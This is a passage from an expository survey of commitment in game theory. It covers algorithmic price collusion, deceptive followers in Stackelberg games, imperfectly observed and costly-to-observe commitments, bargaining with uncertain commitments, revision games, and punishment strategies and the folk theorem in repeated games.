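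High prices can also emerge when neither seller is steering the other. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) studies firms that each run Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the profits it has brought. It proves that, with positive probability, such firms settle permanently on high prices without communicating. A regulator that looked for firms punishing price cuts could miss this.

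All this assumes that firms leave their algorithms alone. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) offered participants an algorithm that had already learned to sustain high prices when it played against itself. Participants often overrode its suggestions. Many who set their own prices undercut those who used it, even though this wasn't profitable. Prices were lower than when no algorithm was available. An algorithm is a weak commitment if its owner can override it at any moment, and even a firm that never overrides its own needs rivals who respond sensibly.

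### Followers who feign other preferences

A leader's best commitment depends on what the follower wants, so the follower may gain by misleading the leader. In the quality game, the provider offers high quality half the time because that is just enough to make the customer buy. Suppose the customer pretends to be fussier and buys only when high quality is certain. A provider that believes this can either always offer high quality and get 2, or lose the sale and get 1, so it always offers high quality. The customer's payoff rises from 1 to 2, and the provider's falls from 2.5 to 2.

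The customer can't push the provider's payoff below 1, because the provider can guarantee itself that much by always offering low quality. Georgios Birmpas and colleagues proved in 2021 that this kind of guarantee is the only limit. A follower that knows the leader's payoffs can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself against any response. In many security games, the attacker's best deception is to act as if it wanted only to hurt the defender, which leaves the defender with its maximin payoff.

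Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, showed that a follower can learn to deceive a leader without knowing the leader's payoffs at the start. It can try different false preferences, watch which commitment the leader chooses for each, and work out the best deception in a manageable number of steps. Their model assumes the leader believes each attempt comes from a new follower, as an online shop might if one customer opened many accounts. Earlier work they cite found that computing the leader's best defence is NP-hard.

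The deception works only if the follower consistently acts on the preferences it pretends to have. If the provider offers high quality 90 percent of the time, buying is worth 1.8 to the customer and refusing is worth 1. A customer that decides afresh would buy, and the provider would learn that the customer is less demanding than it pretended. To maintain the deception, the customer has to refuse offers it would like to accept, so it also needs some ability to commit.

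A leader can benefit from a follower's attempts to mislead it. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) studies a leader that estimates a follower's private information from the follower's past behaviour. In one example, the leader's estimation method is biased and the follower's manipulation partly cancels the bias, so the leader does better than it would with an honest follower.

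## Commitments the other side sees imperfectly

Schelling required that the other side know about a commitment, and the followers in the last two sections mostly knew exactly what the leader had committed to. In practice, a rival may misread a sales report or misjudge the size of a factory. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of such an error can wipe out the leader's whole advantage. Economists have argued since about whether to believe this result, and mainly about what a follower should think when it sees something it didn't expect.

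### Bagwell's example

In this example, the leader chooses high or normal output and the follower chooses low or normal output. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower: low output | Follower: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: high output | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: normal output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, normal output is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also chooses normal output, so both get 4. If the follower sees the leader's choice before choosing, the leader chooses high output, the follower replies with low output, and the leader gets 5.

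Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, which reads "high" or "normal" and is correct 99 percent of the time. Both firms know this. The argument that the leader loses its advantage looks only at pure equilibria:

1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the leader always chooses high output. The follower then expects high output with certainty.
2. If the signal reads "normal", the follower concludes that the signal is wrong, since it is already certain of what the leader did. It chooses low output whatever the signal.
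3. The leader can therefore switch to normal output without provoking any response, and get 6 instead of 5. So this isn't an equilibrium after all.
4. Suppose instead that the follower expects normal output. It dismisses a "high" signal as an error and always chooses normal output. The leader gets 4 from normal output and 3 from high output, so it has no reason to change.

The only pure equilibrium is the one from the simultaneous game, even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times. The argument fails if the signal is perfect, because a "normal" signal could then only mean that the leader had chosen normal output, and the follower would respond to it.

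### A mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens replied that Bagwell's result depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They proved that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small.

To find it in the example, let μ be the probability the follower assigns to high output after seeing the signal. Low output gives the follower 2μ + 3(1 − μ), or 3 − μ, and normal output gives it μ + 4(1 − μ), or 4 − 3μ, so low output is better when μ is above one half.

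Suppose the leader chooses high output with probability x. After a "normal" signal, Bayes' rule gives

μ = 0.01x / (0.01x + 0.99(1 − x)),

which is exactly one half when x = 0.99. At that point a "normal" signal is as likely to be an error as to be true, so the follower is willing to randomize. After a "high" signal it is almost certain that output is high, and it chooses low output.

The follower's probabilities must in turn make the leader indifferent between high and normal output. If the follower chooses low output with probability b after a "normal" signal, the leader gets 5 − 0.02(1 − b) from high output and 4 + 2(0.01 + 0.99b) from normal output. These are equal when b is about 0.49, which gives the leader 4.99 on average, almost the full 5.

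If the signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader chooses high output with probability 1 − ε, and b = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of this example at different levels of accuracy and found that the high-commitment one exists as long as the signal is right at least 75 percent of the time. With an error rate of one in ten, the leader still gets about 4.88. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely chooses high output and gets little more than 4.)

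In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied games with more players. They found that, for almost all payoffs, small noise in observing commitments leaves at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noise-free game approximately intact.

### Which equilibrium to believe

If the pure equilibrium is the right prediction, many economic models overstate the value of commitment. Dixit's incumbent, for example, would gain nothing from building extra capacity if the entrant's estimate of that capacity could be slightly wrong. If the mixed equilibrium is right, a small error would reduce the incumbent's gain only slightly.

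The pure equilibrium has the advantage of being strict, meaning that each player would lose by changing its strategy alone. In the mixed one, the follower has to randomize at precise odds even though it gains nothing by it. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied populations of players who adjust their strategies over time, and in most of their models play can end up at the pure equilibrium. In one class of models, players imitate success or move to better replies, and occasionally experiment at random. If the population is larger than 1/ε, which is 100 for our signal, it spends nearly all its time at the pure equilibrium once experiments are rare. Only one process always led to the Stackelberg outcome. In it, an infinite population moves continuously towards best replies, and Oechssler and Schlag thought its assumptions about what players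 know were unrealistic.

However, the follower has very little reason to stick to the pure equilibrium. If the leader always chooses normal output, a follower who takes every signal at face value makes a mistake one time in a hundred and loses 1 each time, for an average loss of 0.01. If more than about 51 percent of followers take signals at face value, the leader does better by choosing high output. Van Damme and Hurkens also drew on work by Harsanyi and Selten to build a theory of how players select among equilibria, in which players select the mixed equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome.

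### A little doubt about the leader

Bagwell's follower treats any contradictory signal as an error because it is certain what the leader did. If it gave normal output more than a 1 percent chance, a "normal" signal would make normal output more likely than not, and the follower would respond to it.

Such doubt can come from the leader's private information. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, studied a leader that knows something the follower doesn't, such as its own costs. Suppose that, because of their costs, 5 percent of leaders choose normal output and another 5 percent choose high output whatever the follower does, while the other 90 percent have Bagwell's payoffs. Each action then has at least a 5 percent chance, whatever the follower expects of the 90 percent. After either signal, the follower thinks the signal is at least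 84 percent likely to be right, so it acts on it. An ordinary leader then gets 4.98 from high output and 4.02 from normal output, so it chooses high output, and the pure equilibrium without commitment no longer exists.

In this example the private information affects only the leader's payoff. If it also affects the follower's payoff, as in Gal-Or's model, the leader may or may not keep its advantage.

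Mistakes can also create doubt. Oechssler and Schlag cite 1996 work by Adolph showing that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their strategies. In Bagwell's example, if the leader means to choose high output but chooses wrongly 2 percent of the time, the follower has enough doubt to take a "normal" signal seriously.

Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, would change the rule for beliefs instead. Kim finds it unreasonable for a follower to keep its expectation after seeing a signal that would almost never occur if the expectation were true. Under Kim's rule, a follower that receives a sufficiently unlikely signal may believe anything. This permits the Stackelberg outcome again, but also the outcome without commitment and, in larger games, many others. Unlike doubt about the leader's costs or competence,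 Kim's rule gives the follower no reason for its new belief.

A signal that is sometimes missing weakens commitment much less than one that is sometimes wrong. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, consider a follower that either sees the leader's move perfectly or sees nothing, and a leader that doesn't know which. With Bagwell's payoffs, suppose the follower sees the move 60 percent of the time and assumes high output otherwise. Normal output would give the leader 6 when the follower saw nothing and 4 when it saw the move, an average of 4.8, while high output gives it 5. High output is at least as good for the leader as normal output whenever the follower sees the move at least half the time.

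### When looking costs something

Finding out what someone has committed to usually takes effort, such as reading a contract or checking an AI agent's code. Suppose the follower can see the leader's move perfectly, but only by paying a small fee. In a pure equilibrium the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it never pays. The leader's move then can't influence the follower, so the leader may as well choose its best reply to the follower's move, as in the simultaneous game.

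In Bagwell's example, mixed strategies solve this problem as well. With a fee of 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses high output 99 percent of the time. The follower looks half the time and otherwise chooses low output without looking. Looking gains the follower 1 in the 1 percent of cases where the leader chose normal output, so the average gain equals the fee. The leader gets 5 from high output. It gets 6 or 4 with equal chances from normal output, which also averages 5.

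But a leader with many possible outputs may be unable to keep the follower guessing. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, showed this for contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize. The same reasoning applies to the quantity duopoly, where a firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns q(24 − q − r):

1. Suppose the follower looks with probability p and otherwise produces some fixed amount r. The leader's average profit is then p × q(24 − q)/2 + (1 − p) × q(24 − q − r).
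2. As q rises, this profit rises to a single peak and then falls. The leader therefore has exactly one best output and won't randomize.
3. The follower can work out that output, so it doesn't pay to look, and p is zero.
4. The leader then has to choose a best reply to r, and both firms produce 8.

If looking costs even a fraction of a cent, the leader earns 64 instead of 72. The follower earns 64 instead of 36, because the leader knows it won't look. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, extended the result to standard models of competition in quantities and prices. They also found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational.

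The leader keeps its advantage if the follower can learn something by observing it that the follower couldn't have predicted. Morgan and Várdy compare lobbying with a long-jump competition. A rival can find out how much a pressure group has spent on lobbying, but not how well the money worked until the vote. If the rival can predict the spending, it has no reason to pay to find out. In the long jump, the second jumper can see how far the first one jumped, which depends partly on luck. Seeing the distance is worth a small fee even if the first jumper's effort was entirely predictable, so that effort can still influence the second jumper's.

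Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that real followers are never completely certain about a leader's behaviour, so they nearly always have some reason to check it. In Bagwell's example, a follower that expects high output but thinks there is a 3 percent chance of normal output would pay up to 0.03 to find out which the leader chose.

### Judging a random plan from a few observations

A follower facing a mixed commitment often can't see the leader's probabilities and has to estimate them from a limited number of past actions. Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, studied how a leader should choose its probabilities in this case. They assumed that the follower trusts the leader to keep the probabilities fixed and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities.

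In the quality game, the provider's ideal commitment was to offer high quality exactly half the time. Suppose the customer looks at an odd number of past services and buys if more than half were good. Under that commitment, the customer buys only half the time, and the provider's average payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.5. The provider would do better by always offering high quality, which would earn it 2. More observations don't help, because the observed share of good services is still as likely to fall below one half as above it.

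The provider should therefore offer high quality more often than half the time, by a margin that depends on how much the customer has seen.

| Past services the customer has seen | Best share of high quality | Provider's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 9 | 79% | 2.16 |
| 25 | 70% | 2.27 |
| 101 | 62% | 2.37 |

Muthukumar and Sahai proved that with adjustments like this, the leader's shortfall from its Stackelberg payoff shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. They also showed that any gain above that payoff from exploiting the follower's errors shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

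They also simulated random security games with five targets. The ideal commitment did badly on average when the attacker had seen only a limited number of patrols, and the adjusted one did much better. Zero-sum games need no adjustment, because a follower that misjudges the odds can only help the leader. In one of their zero-sum examples, the leader's average payoff is 3/4 against a follower that has seen a single action and 1/2 against one that knows the odds.

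### Noisy and costly observation in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with students in Berlin. Their payoffs had the same equilibrium odds as Bagwell's example. The leader earned 4.80 German marks in the Stackelberg outcome and 3.20 in the simultaneous one. In the noisy treatments, leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope, then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the signal on the outside was true. The follower chose before opening the envelope. Everyone met a new partner in each round.

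Each of the three main treatments had 20 pairs and five rounds. A further session had 11 pairs and ten rounds. The table shows how many leaders chose the equivalent of high output.

| Chance of a wrong signal | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10 percent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
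| 10 percent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium had some support in the first round when the noise was high, but leaders moved away from it as they gained experience. With 1 percent noise, they committed more often than with none. Huck and Müller suspected that students in the treatment without noise had become bored and were trying something different, since few had been punished for committing. Their published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), covers four versions of the game and also finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

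Huck and Müller suggest that experienced players may have reached van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the last rounds fit it, but the followers' choices over the whole experiment fit it less well. In that equilibrium, followers who see a signal equivalent to "normal" choose low output 49 percent of the time with 1 percent noise and 38 percent with 10 percent noise. In the noisy sessions, followers who saw that signal chose low output only 14 times in 102. Most followers seem to have believed the signal, and leaders learned that they could rely on this.

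Morgan and Várdy (2004), in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, ran experiments on games in which the follower has to pay to see the leader's move. Such games make it easier to tell the pure and mixed equilibria apart, because in the pure equilibrium followers never look. In the mixed equilibrium of Bagwell's example, they look half the time whether the fee is 0.01 or 0.1, because that rate keeps the leader indifferent.

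## Commitments that can fail or be taken back

A commitment that the other side hasn't seen yet causes more trouble when both sides can make one. Schelling's house buyer and seller lose the sale if their binding letters cross in the post. Each letter binds its writer once signed, so the buyer and seller each have to consider, before signing, that the other may already have signed. Schelling notes that this favours someone known to be out of reach of messages. The other side can't deter that person from committing by sending a letter, so it has to hold back.

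Most real commitments are not absolute. A union leader who has promised the members $2 can still accept $1.60, but doing so would damage the leader's standing, and the leader may not know beforehand by how much.

### Demanding first and learning the cost later

Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, used this uncertainty to explain why talks fail. In the model, two sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side learns how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing.

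*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) gives a simple version in which backing down costs either nothing or more than the whole sum at stake. Each side faces the high cost with probability q. If both sides back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what is left.

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 and q is 20 percent. If both demanded 50, they would agree at once. Now suppose Ann demands 65 instead. Bob will back down if he can, because he would get nothing by sticking to his demand if Ann were stuck with hers. Ann can still accept Bob's offer of 50 if backing down is free for her. Her average payoff from demanding 65 is about 55, which is more than 50, so two demands of 50 are not an equilibrium.

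In one equilibrium, both demand 60. With probability q², or 4 percent here, neither can back down and they lose the whole 100, although both would have been better off with many ways of dividing it. Each averages 48, 2 less than if both had demanded half. Dutta proves that an equilibrium with this q² risk of impasse exists for any q between 0 and 1. If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse.

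The risk can disappear if both sides learn each other's costs before deciding whether to back down, as they often do in public disputes. Dutta's example is the 2011 campaign in India for a stronger anti-corruption bill. At first, nobody knew whose side the public would take. Huge rallies then showed that the campaign's leader, Anna Hazare, would lose far more by backing down than the government would, and the government gave way.

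In this version of the model, costs can take any value in a range, and both sides learn them almost exactly. A higher demand now has the extra drawback of making the other side more likely to stick, because it leaves that side with less to gain from conceding. Dutta finds that this rules out impasse if high costs are likely enough, or if both sides face the same cost.

### When both sides know the cost of retreat

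Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, assumes that both sides know the costs of backing down from a demand from the start, and that these costs rise with the size of the concession. If their demands are incompatible, they compromise, and each bears the cost of its own concession. The compromise follows the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains.

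If side i loses kᵢ for every unit it concedes, the model has a single equilibrium, in which side i's share is

(1 + kᵢ) / (2 + k₁ + k₂).

The two demands add up to exactly the whole, so neither side has to back down. If the penalty for each unit conceded is 3 for Ann and 1 for Bob, Ann gets 4/6 of the total, or about 67 out of 100, and Bob gets about 33.

To see why the higher cost helps Ann, suppose both were demanding 50 and she raised her demand to 60. These are three of the possible compromises.

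| Ann's and Bob's shares | Ann's gain after costs | Bob's gain after costs | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 60 | 30 | 1,800 |
| 55 and 45 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 50 and 50 | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

The rule picks the first, because giving up 10 costs Bob less than it would cost Ann. She can therefore keep raising her demand up to 67. If she demanded 70 while Bob demanded 33, the compromise would give her about 68, and the cost of backing down from 70 would leave her with less than 62.

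Ann's cost of 3 is far too small to rule out a retreat, but it still improves her share. Even very weak commitments can affect a deal. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* studies bargainers whose commitments probably won't bind them. As both sides' power to commit shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches a generalized form of Nash's rule.

The single equilibrium depends on the option to compromise. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) keeps Muthoo's costs but, as in Crawford's model, allows each side only to stick to its own demand or accept the other's offer. Ann's equilibrium share can then be anything from 60 to 80.

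Ann can't get more than 80, because a higher demand would let Bob commit himself to a counter-demand that she would then accept. Suppose she demands 85 and he demands 31 instead of the remaining 15. If he backed down, he would get 15 and pay 16, so he won't. If Ann backs down, she gets 69 and pays 48, which leaves her with 21. That is better than nothing, so she gives way.

### Paying to gamble

In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen published a model in which merely trying to commit has a small cost. If neither side commits, they divide the sum according to some default, such as an equal split. If only one commits, the other concedes. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, summarizes why nobody in this model commits to a moderate demand:

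1. Committing to the default share or less is pointless, because staying flexible gives at least as much and costs nothing.
2. Anyone who commits therefore demands more than the default share, so two commitments always clash.
3. A commitment then succeeds only against a flexible opponent, who will concede any amount. A player who commits may as well demand everything.

Suppose the sum is 100, the default is an equal split, and trying to commit costs 1. If commitments always hold, there are three equilibria. In one, Ann commits and takes everything, and in another, Bob does. In the third, each commits with probability 98 percent, so they clash about 96 percent of the time and each gets 1 on average.

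If commitments sometimes fail, the two peaceful outcomes disappear. Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds 90 percent of the time. If Bob tries to commit to taking everything and Ann stays flexible, she gets half whenever his attempt fails, for an average of 5. If she tries too, she averages 8.5, because hers is sometimes the only commitment that holds. If Bob stays flexible, she averages 94 by trying and 50 by not trying. Ann therefore does better by trying whatever Bob does, and the same is true for Bob. So both try, and their commitments clash 81 percent of the time, although each would get 50 if neither tried.

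Dutta objects that in this model a commitment is equally likely to hold whatever the player demands. In Dutta's own model, where costs vary over a range, nobody demands everything in equilibrium, because the opponent would then have no reason to concede.

The model also assumes that a clash destroys the whole sum. In a later model, from 2014, Ellingsen and Miettinen let the two sides go on bargaining. Commitments lapse at random times, and a player whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. Both sides start with incompatible demands and reach a deal when one commitment lapses, so the clash causes delay instead of permanent impasse.

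How long commitments last also affects the terms. A player whose commitment lapses can accept the other's offer or commit again and go back to waiting, so the offer has to be worth at least as much as waiting. In a simplified version where both sides discount the future at 10 percent a year, the player who gives way gets about 48 of the 100 if commitments last an average of one year, but only 33 if they last an average of ten, because committing again would mean a much longer wait.

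When more than two people bargain, the voting rule affects whether attempts at commitment lead to wasteful conflict. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, by Miettinen and Christoph Vanberg, lets players declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than a certain amount, but these declarations bind only with some probability. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful conflict, and conflict is avoidable only if the group is small and declarations are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient because a majority can leave out someone who demands too much, which makes an aggressive declaration risky.

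Pei's model adds repeated bargaining between the same two people, with each settlement becoming the default for the next round. A player who stays flexible and loses everything in one round therefore starts the next from a default of nothing. Pei constructs equilibria in which patient players who give up little by committing both commit to exactly half in almost every round. A player could avoid that small loss by staying flexible, but would then risk facing a demand for everything. Each player occasionally stays flexible or demands everything, though both become rare as patience grows and the loss from committing shrinks. The model also allows frequent conflict once the default gives one side everything, so an equal split is not assured.

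### Locking in before a deadline

All these models fix in advance when the players can commit. In a 2008 model by Guillermo Caruana and Liran Einav, the timing follows from the cost of changing plans. Players announce plans long before a deadline and can change them as often as they like, but the cost of each change rises from almost nothing to a prohibitive level as the deadline approaches. Announcements therefore become binding only late in the game. Caruana and Einav proved that with two players and two actions each, the game has a single subgame perfect equilibrium, whoever moves first.

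In the entry game, an incumbent that plans to fight would gain 2 by switching to accommodation, so it will switch as long as switching costs less than 2. An entrant that expects a fight would gain 1 by withdrawing, so it will withdraw only while withdrawing costs less than 1. If both firms face the same rising costs, the entrant is locked in first. It stays in until withdrawing is too expensive, and the incumbent then has to accommodate.

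If changing plans costs the incumbent more than twice as much as the entrant, the incumbent is instead the first to be locked in. It is committed to fighting while the entrant can still afford to withdraw, so the entrant stays out. Similarly, in Schelling's example of two drivers, the one with the last chance to avoid the crash has to give way.

### Revision games

In a revision game, players prepare actions before a deadline, watch what the others prepare, and play whatever they have prepared when the deadline arrives. Changing plans is free, but the chances to do so arrive at random. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) applies this model to stock exchanges, where traders can revise their orders before the market opens, and to election campaigns. Players can sometimes cooperate even though they play the game only once.

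*Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications* (Kamada and Kandori, 2019) gives an example in which two people produce goods for each other. Giving an amount a lowers the giver's payoff by a² and raises the receiver's by a. In an ordinary one-shot game, neither gives anything, although each would gain 0.25 if both gave 0.5.

Now suppose both people get chances to revise at the same moments, once an hour on average. In the best equilibrium of the kind Kamada and Kandori study, both prepare to give 0.5 until an hour before the deadline. At any later chance, they cut the amount to half the number of hours left, so they prepare 0.25 with 30 minutes to go and 0.05 with six minutes to go. If either departs from this plan, both switch to zero at the next chance.

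If a chance arrives with 30 minutes left, Ann could cheat by preparing zero instead of 0.25, which would save her 0.0625 if no further chance came. The probability of that is about 61 percent, so cheating saves her 0.038 on average. If another chance does come, Bob will cut his own gift to zero, and the cooperation she would lose is also worth 0.038 on average. Cheating therefore brings her no net gain. If her planned gift at that moment were any larger, with the later amounts unchanged, she would cheat.

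No chance to revise is recognizably the last, so cooperation doesn't unravel from the end. But the probability of another chance shrinks as the deadline approaches, so the temptation to cheat has to shrink faster than the benefit of cooperating. In this example it does, because the giver of a small gift loses very little compared with what the receiver gains. If the giver always lost half of what the receiver gained, the temptation would not shrink fast enough, and neither person would ever prepare to give anything.

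In the example, each person averages about 74 percent of what full cooperation would bring. Kamada (2012), in *Essays in Revision Games*, reports that two firms choosing quantities can expect more than 96 percent of the profit they would make by colluding fully. Firms that compete on price can't collude if their products are identical, but they can if the products differ, and they do better the greater the difference.

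The outcome changes if the players get chances to revise at different times. Kamada finds that when one outcome is best for both players, they always reach it. When they want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome to coordinate on, the result depends on their payoffs and on how often each can revise. With symmetric payoffs, the player with fewer chances to revise has the advantage, because that player is less likely to be able to give way in time, which gives the other more reason to do so.

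### Evidence from the laboratory

Ala Avoyan and João Ramos tested a procedure much like a revision game in an experiment published in 2023. Participants played a game in which everyone's earnings depend on the lowest effort in the group, which often leads everyone to make little effort. Some participants announced their efforts and could revise them at random moments before a deadline, when their last announcements took effect. They earned more than participants whose announcements were not binding. The experiment tested coordination, so it does not show whether revisions can sustain cooperation when each person is tempted to cheat.

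In their review of earlier work, Chlass and Miettinen describe another experiment, by Chen and co-authors in 2024, in which responders in an ultimatum game chose how binding their demands would be. Each responder announced the smallest offer they would accept and chose a penalty for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make backing down unprofitable, but many responders chose penalties too small to bind them. Knowing whether the proposer had also committed did not change what responders did, which suggests that they were not thinking much about the risk of a clash.

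In one version of Chlass and Miettinen's own experiment, 96 students divided 12 euros in pairs, with both sides making irrevocable demands at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Over 16 rounds with changing partners, almost all the students came to demand 5 or 6 euros, and incompatible demands nearly disappeared, apparently because an equal split was an obvious choice for both sides. But their commitments were free and never failed, so nobody could gamble on being the only one bound. That gamble produces the conflict in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model.

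## Punishment threats in repeated games

The incumbent in the entry game needed a bond because it expected to face the entrant only once. Suppose instead that the two firms face the same situation every year, with no final year. As long as the incumbent has fought every entry so far, the entrant stays out. If the incumbent ever accommodates, both firms expect it to accommodate from then on, and the entrant comes in every year.

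Suppose the entrant comes in by mistake. If the incumbent fights, it gets −1 this year and 2 in every later year as a monopolist. If it accommodates, it gets 1 this year and 1 in every later year. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. (If the game might end before then, δ includes the chance that it continues.) Fighting is worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) and accommodating is worth 1/(1 − δ), so the incumbent is willing to fight if δ is at least 2/3. The threat is then credible without a bond or contract, because the incumbent earns enough in later years to make up for the loss from fighting.

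### Retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma

Most work on repeated threats uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get 1. If they play indefinitely, they can cooperate under the threat that any defection will make both of them defect forever. Cooperating is then worth 3/(1 − δ) to Ann. Defecting gets her 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). She cooperates if

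3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ,

which means that δ must be at least 1/2. The threat is subgame perfect. Once Ann expects Bob to defect in every round, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, and Bob is in the same position.

A shorter punishment requires more patience. If both players defect for only two rounds before cooperating again, a cheater gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. That deters cheating only if δ + δ² is at least 1, so δ must be about 0.62 or more. One round of mutual defection is never enough with these payoffs, because a loss of 2 in the next round counts for less than a gain of 2 now.

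The threat also fails if both players know which round is the last, because by backward induction they then defect in every round. Cooperation can still occur in models of reputation, where players are slightly unsure what kind of opponent they face.

### The folk theorem

Repetition makes the threat of permanent retaliation credible, and this threat can sustain many arrangements besides equal cooperation, including exploitative ones. Suppose the arrangement is that Ann cooperates in every round while Bob defects in every second one. She averages about 1.5 and he averages about 4. If Ann is patient enough, she accepts this, because she would otherwise get 1 in every round.

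The folk theorem describes which average payoffs punishment threats can sustain. Game theorists knew an early version long before anyone published it, hence the name. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold the player to when the player responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. The theorem covers any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by some mixture of outcomes and that gives each player more than their minimax payoff. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves that for any such pair, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those averages if δ is close enough to 1. The proof assumes that the players can coordinate on a public random signal, such as a coin toss. Without one, they can still get as close to those averages as they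 like.

The hard part of the proof is getting players to carry out punishments that hurt them. Mutual defection poses no such problem, since each player's defection is a best reply to the other's. But in one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, both players get 1 if both choose C and −1 if both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose D gets −2 and the other gets 0. A player can hold a cheater to 0 by choosing D, but loses 2 in every round of doing so. In earlier proofs, which assumed that players do not discount the future, a player who refused to punish faced a longer punishment, anyone who refused to inflict that one faced a longer one still, and so on. This fails with discounting because rounds far in the future hardly matter, so lengthening a punishment eventually makes it little worse.

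In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution, both players choose D for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, then return to the original plan. A player who stops early gets 0 instead of −1 in that round, but the count starts again. Both players keep choosing D so that they can return to the plan.

With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition. Suppose three players each choose between two actions, and all get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no subgame perfect equilibrium gives the players an average below 1/4. Their payoffs are always identical, so nobody can reward the punishers without also rewarding the player who deviated. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore required the possible payoffs to vary enough that each player could be treated differently. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The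 Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, showed that it is enough that no two players have the same preferences over outcomes.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

Dilip Abreu (1988) showed in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* that players who discount the future need only a simple penal code, not a plan that responds differently to every possible history of offences. The code consists of an initial path, which the players follow if nobody deviates, and one punishment path for each player. Whenever a player deviates, from the initial path or from anyone's punishment, everyone switches to the start of that player's punishment path. For example, if Bob fails to punish Ann, the players stop punishing Ann and begin punishing Bob. If Ann resists her own punishment, her punishment starts again.

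The punishment doesn't have to depend on how a player deviated. If a subgame perfect equilibrium can support an outcome, players can also support it by responding to every deviation with the subgame perfect equilibrium that is worst for the deviator.

In markets with similar firms, the punishment often takes a stick-and-carrot form, which Abreu described in 1986. All the firms suffer a short, harsh price war and then return to high prices. For example, in the quantity duopoly from the discussion of Stackelberg leadership, a firm that produces q while its rival produces r earns q(24 − q − r). If the firms collude by producing 6 each, each earns 72. A firm that cheats does best by producing 9, which earns 81. The table compares three punishments.

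| After any deviation | Each firm's profit per round of punishment | Smallest δ that sustains collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce 8 forever | 64 | 0.53 |
| Both produce 10 for one round, then 6 again | 40 | 0.28 |
| Both produce 12 for one round, then 6 again | 0 | 0.50 |

Producing 8 forever is the counterpart of permanent defection. Producing 10 for just one round deters cheating even when firms are much less patient. A firm that cheats on the collusion gains 9 and loses 32 in the next round. A firm that cuts its output to 7 during the punishment also gains 9, because it earns 49 instead of 40, and also loses 32 by delaying the return to collusion by a round. Deterring either deviation therefore requires a discount factor δ of at least 9/32.

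One round at an output of 12 is a harsher punishment but harder to enforce. A firm could then earn 36 by cutting its output to 6, so only fairly patient firms would go through with the price war.

### Calling off the punishment

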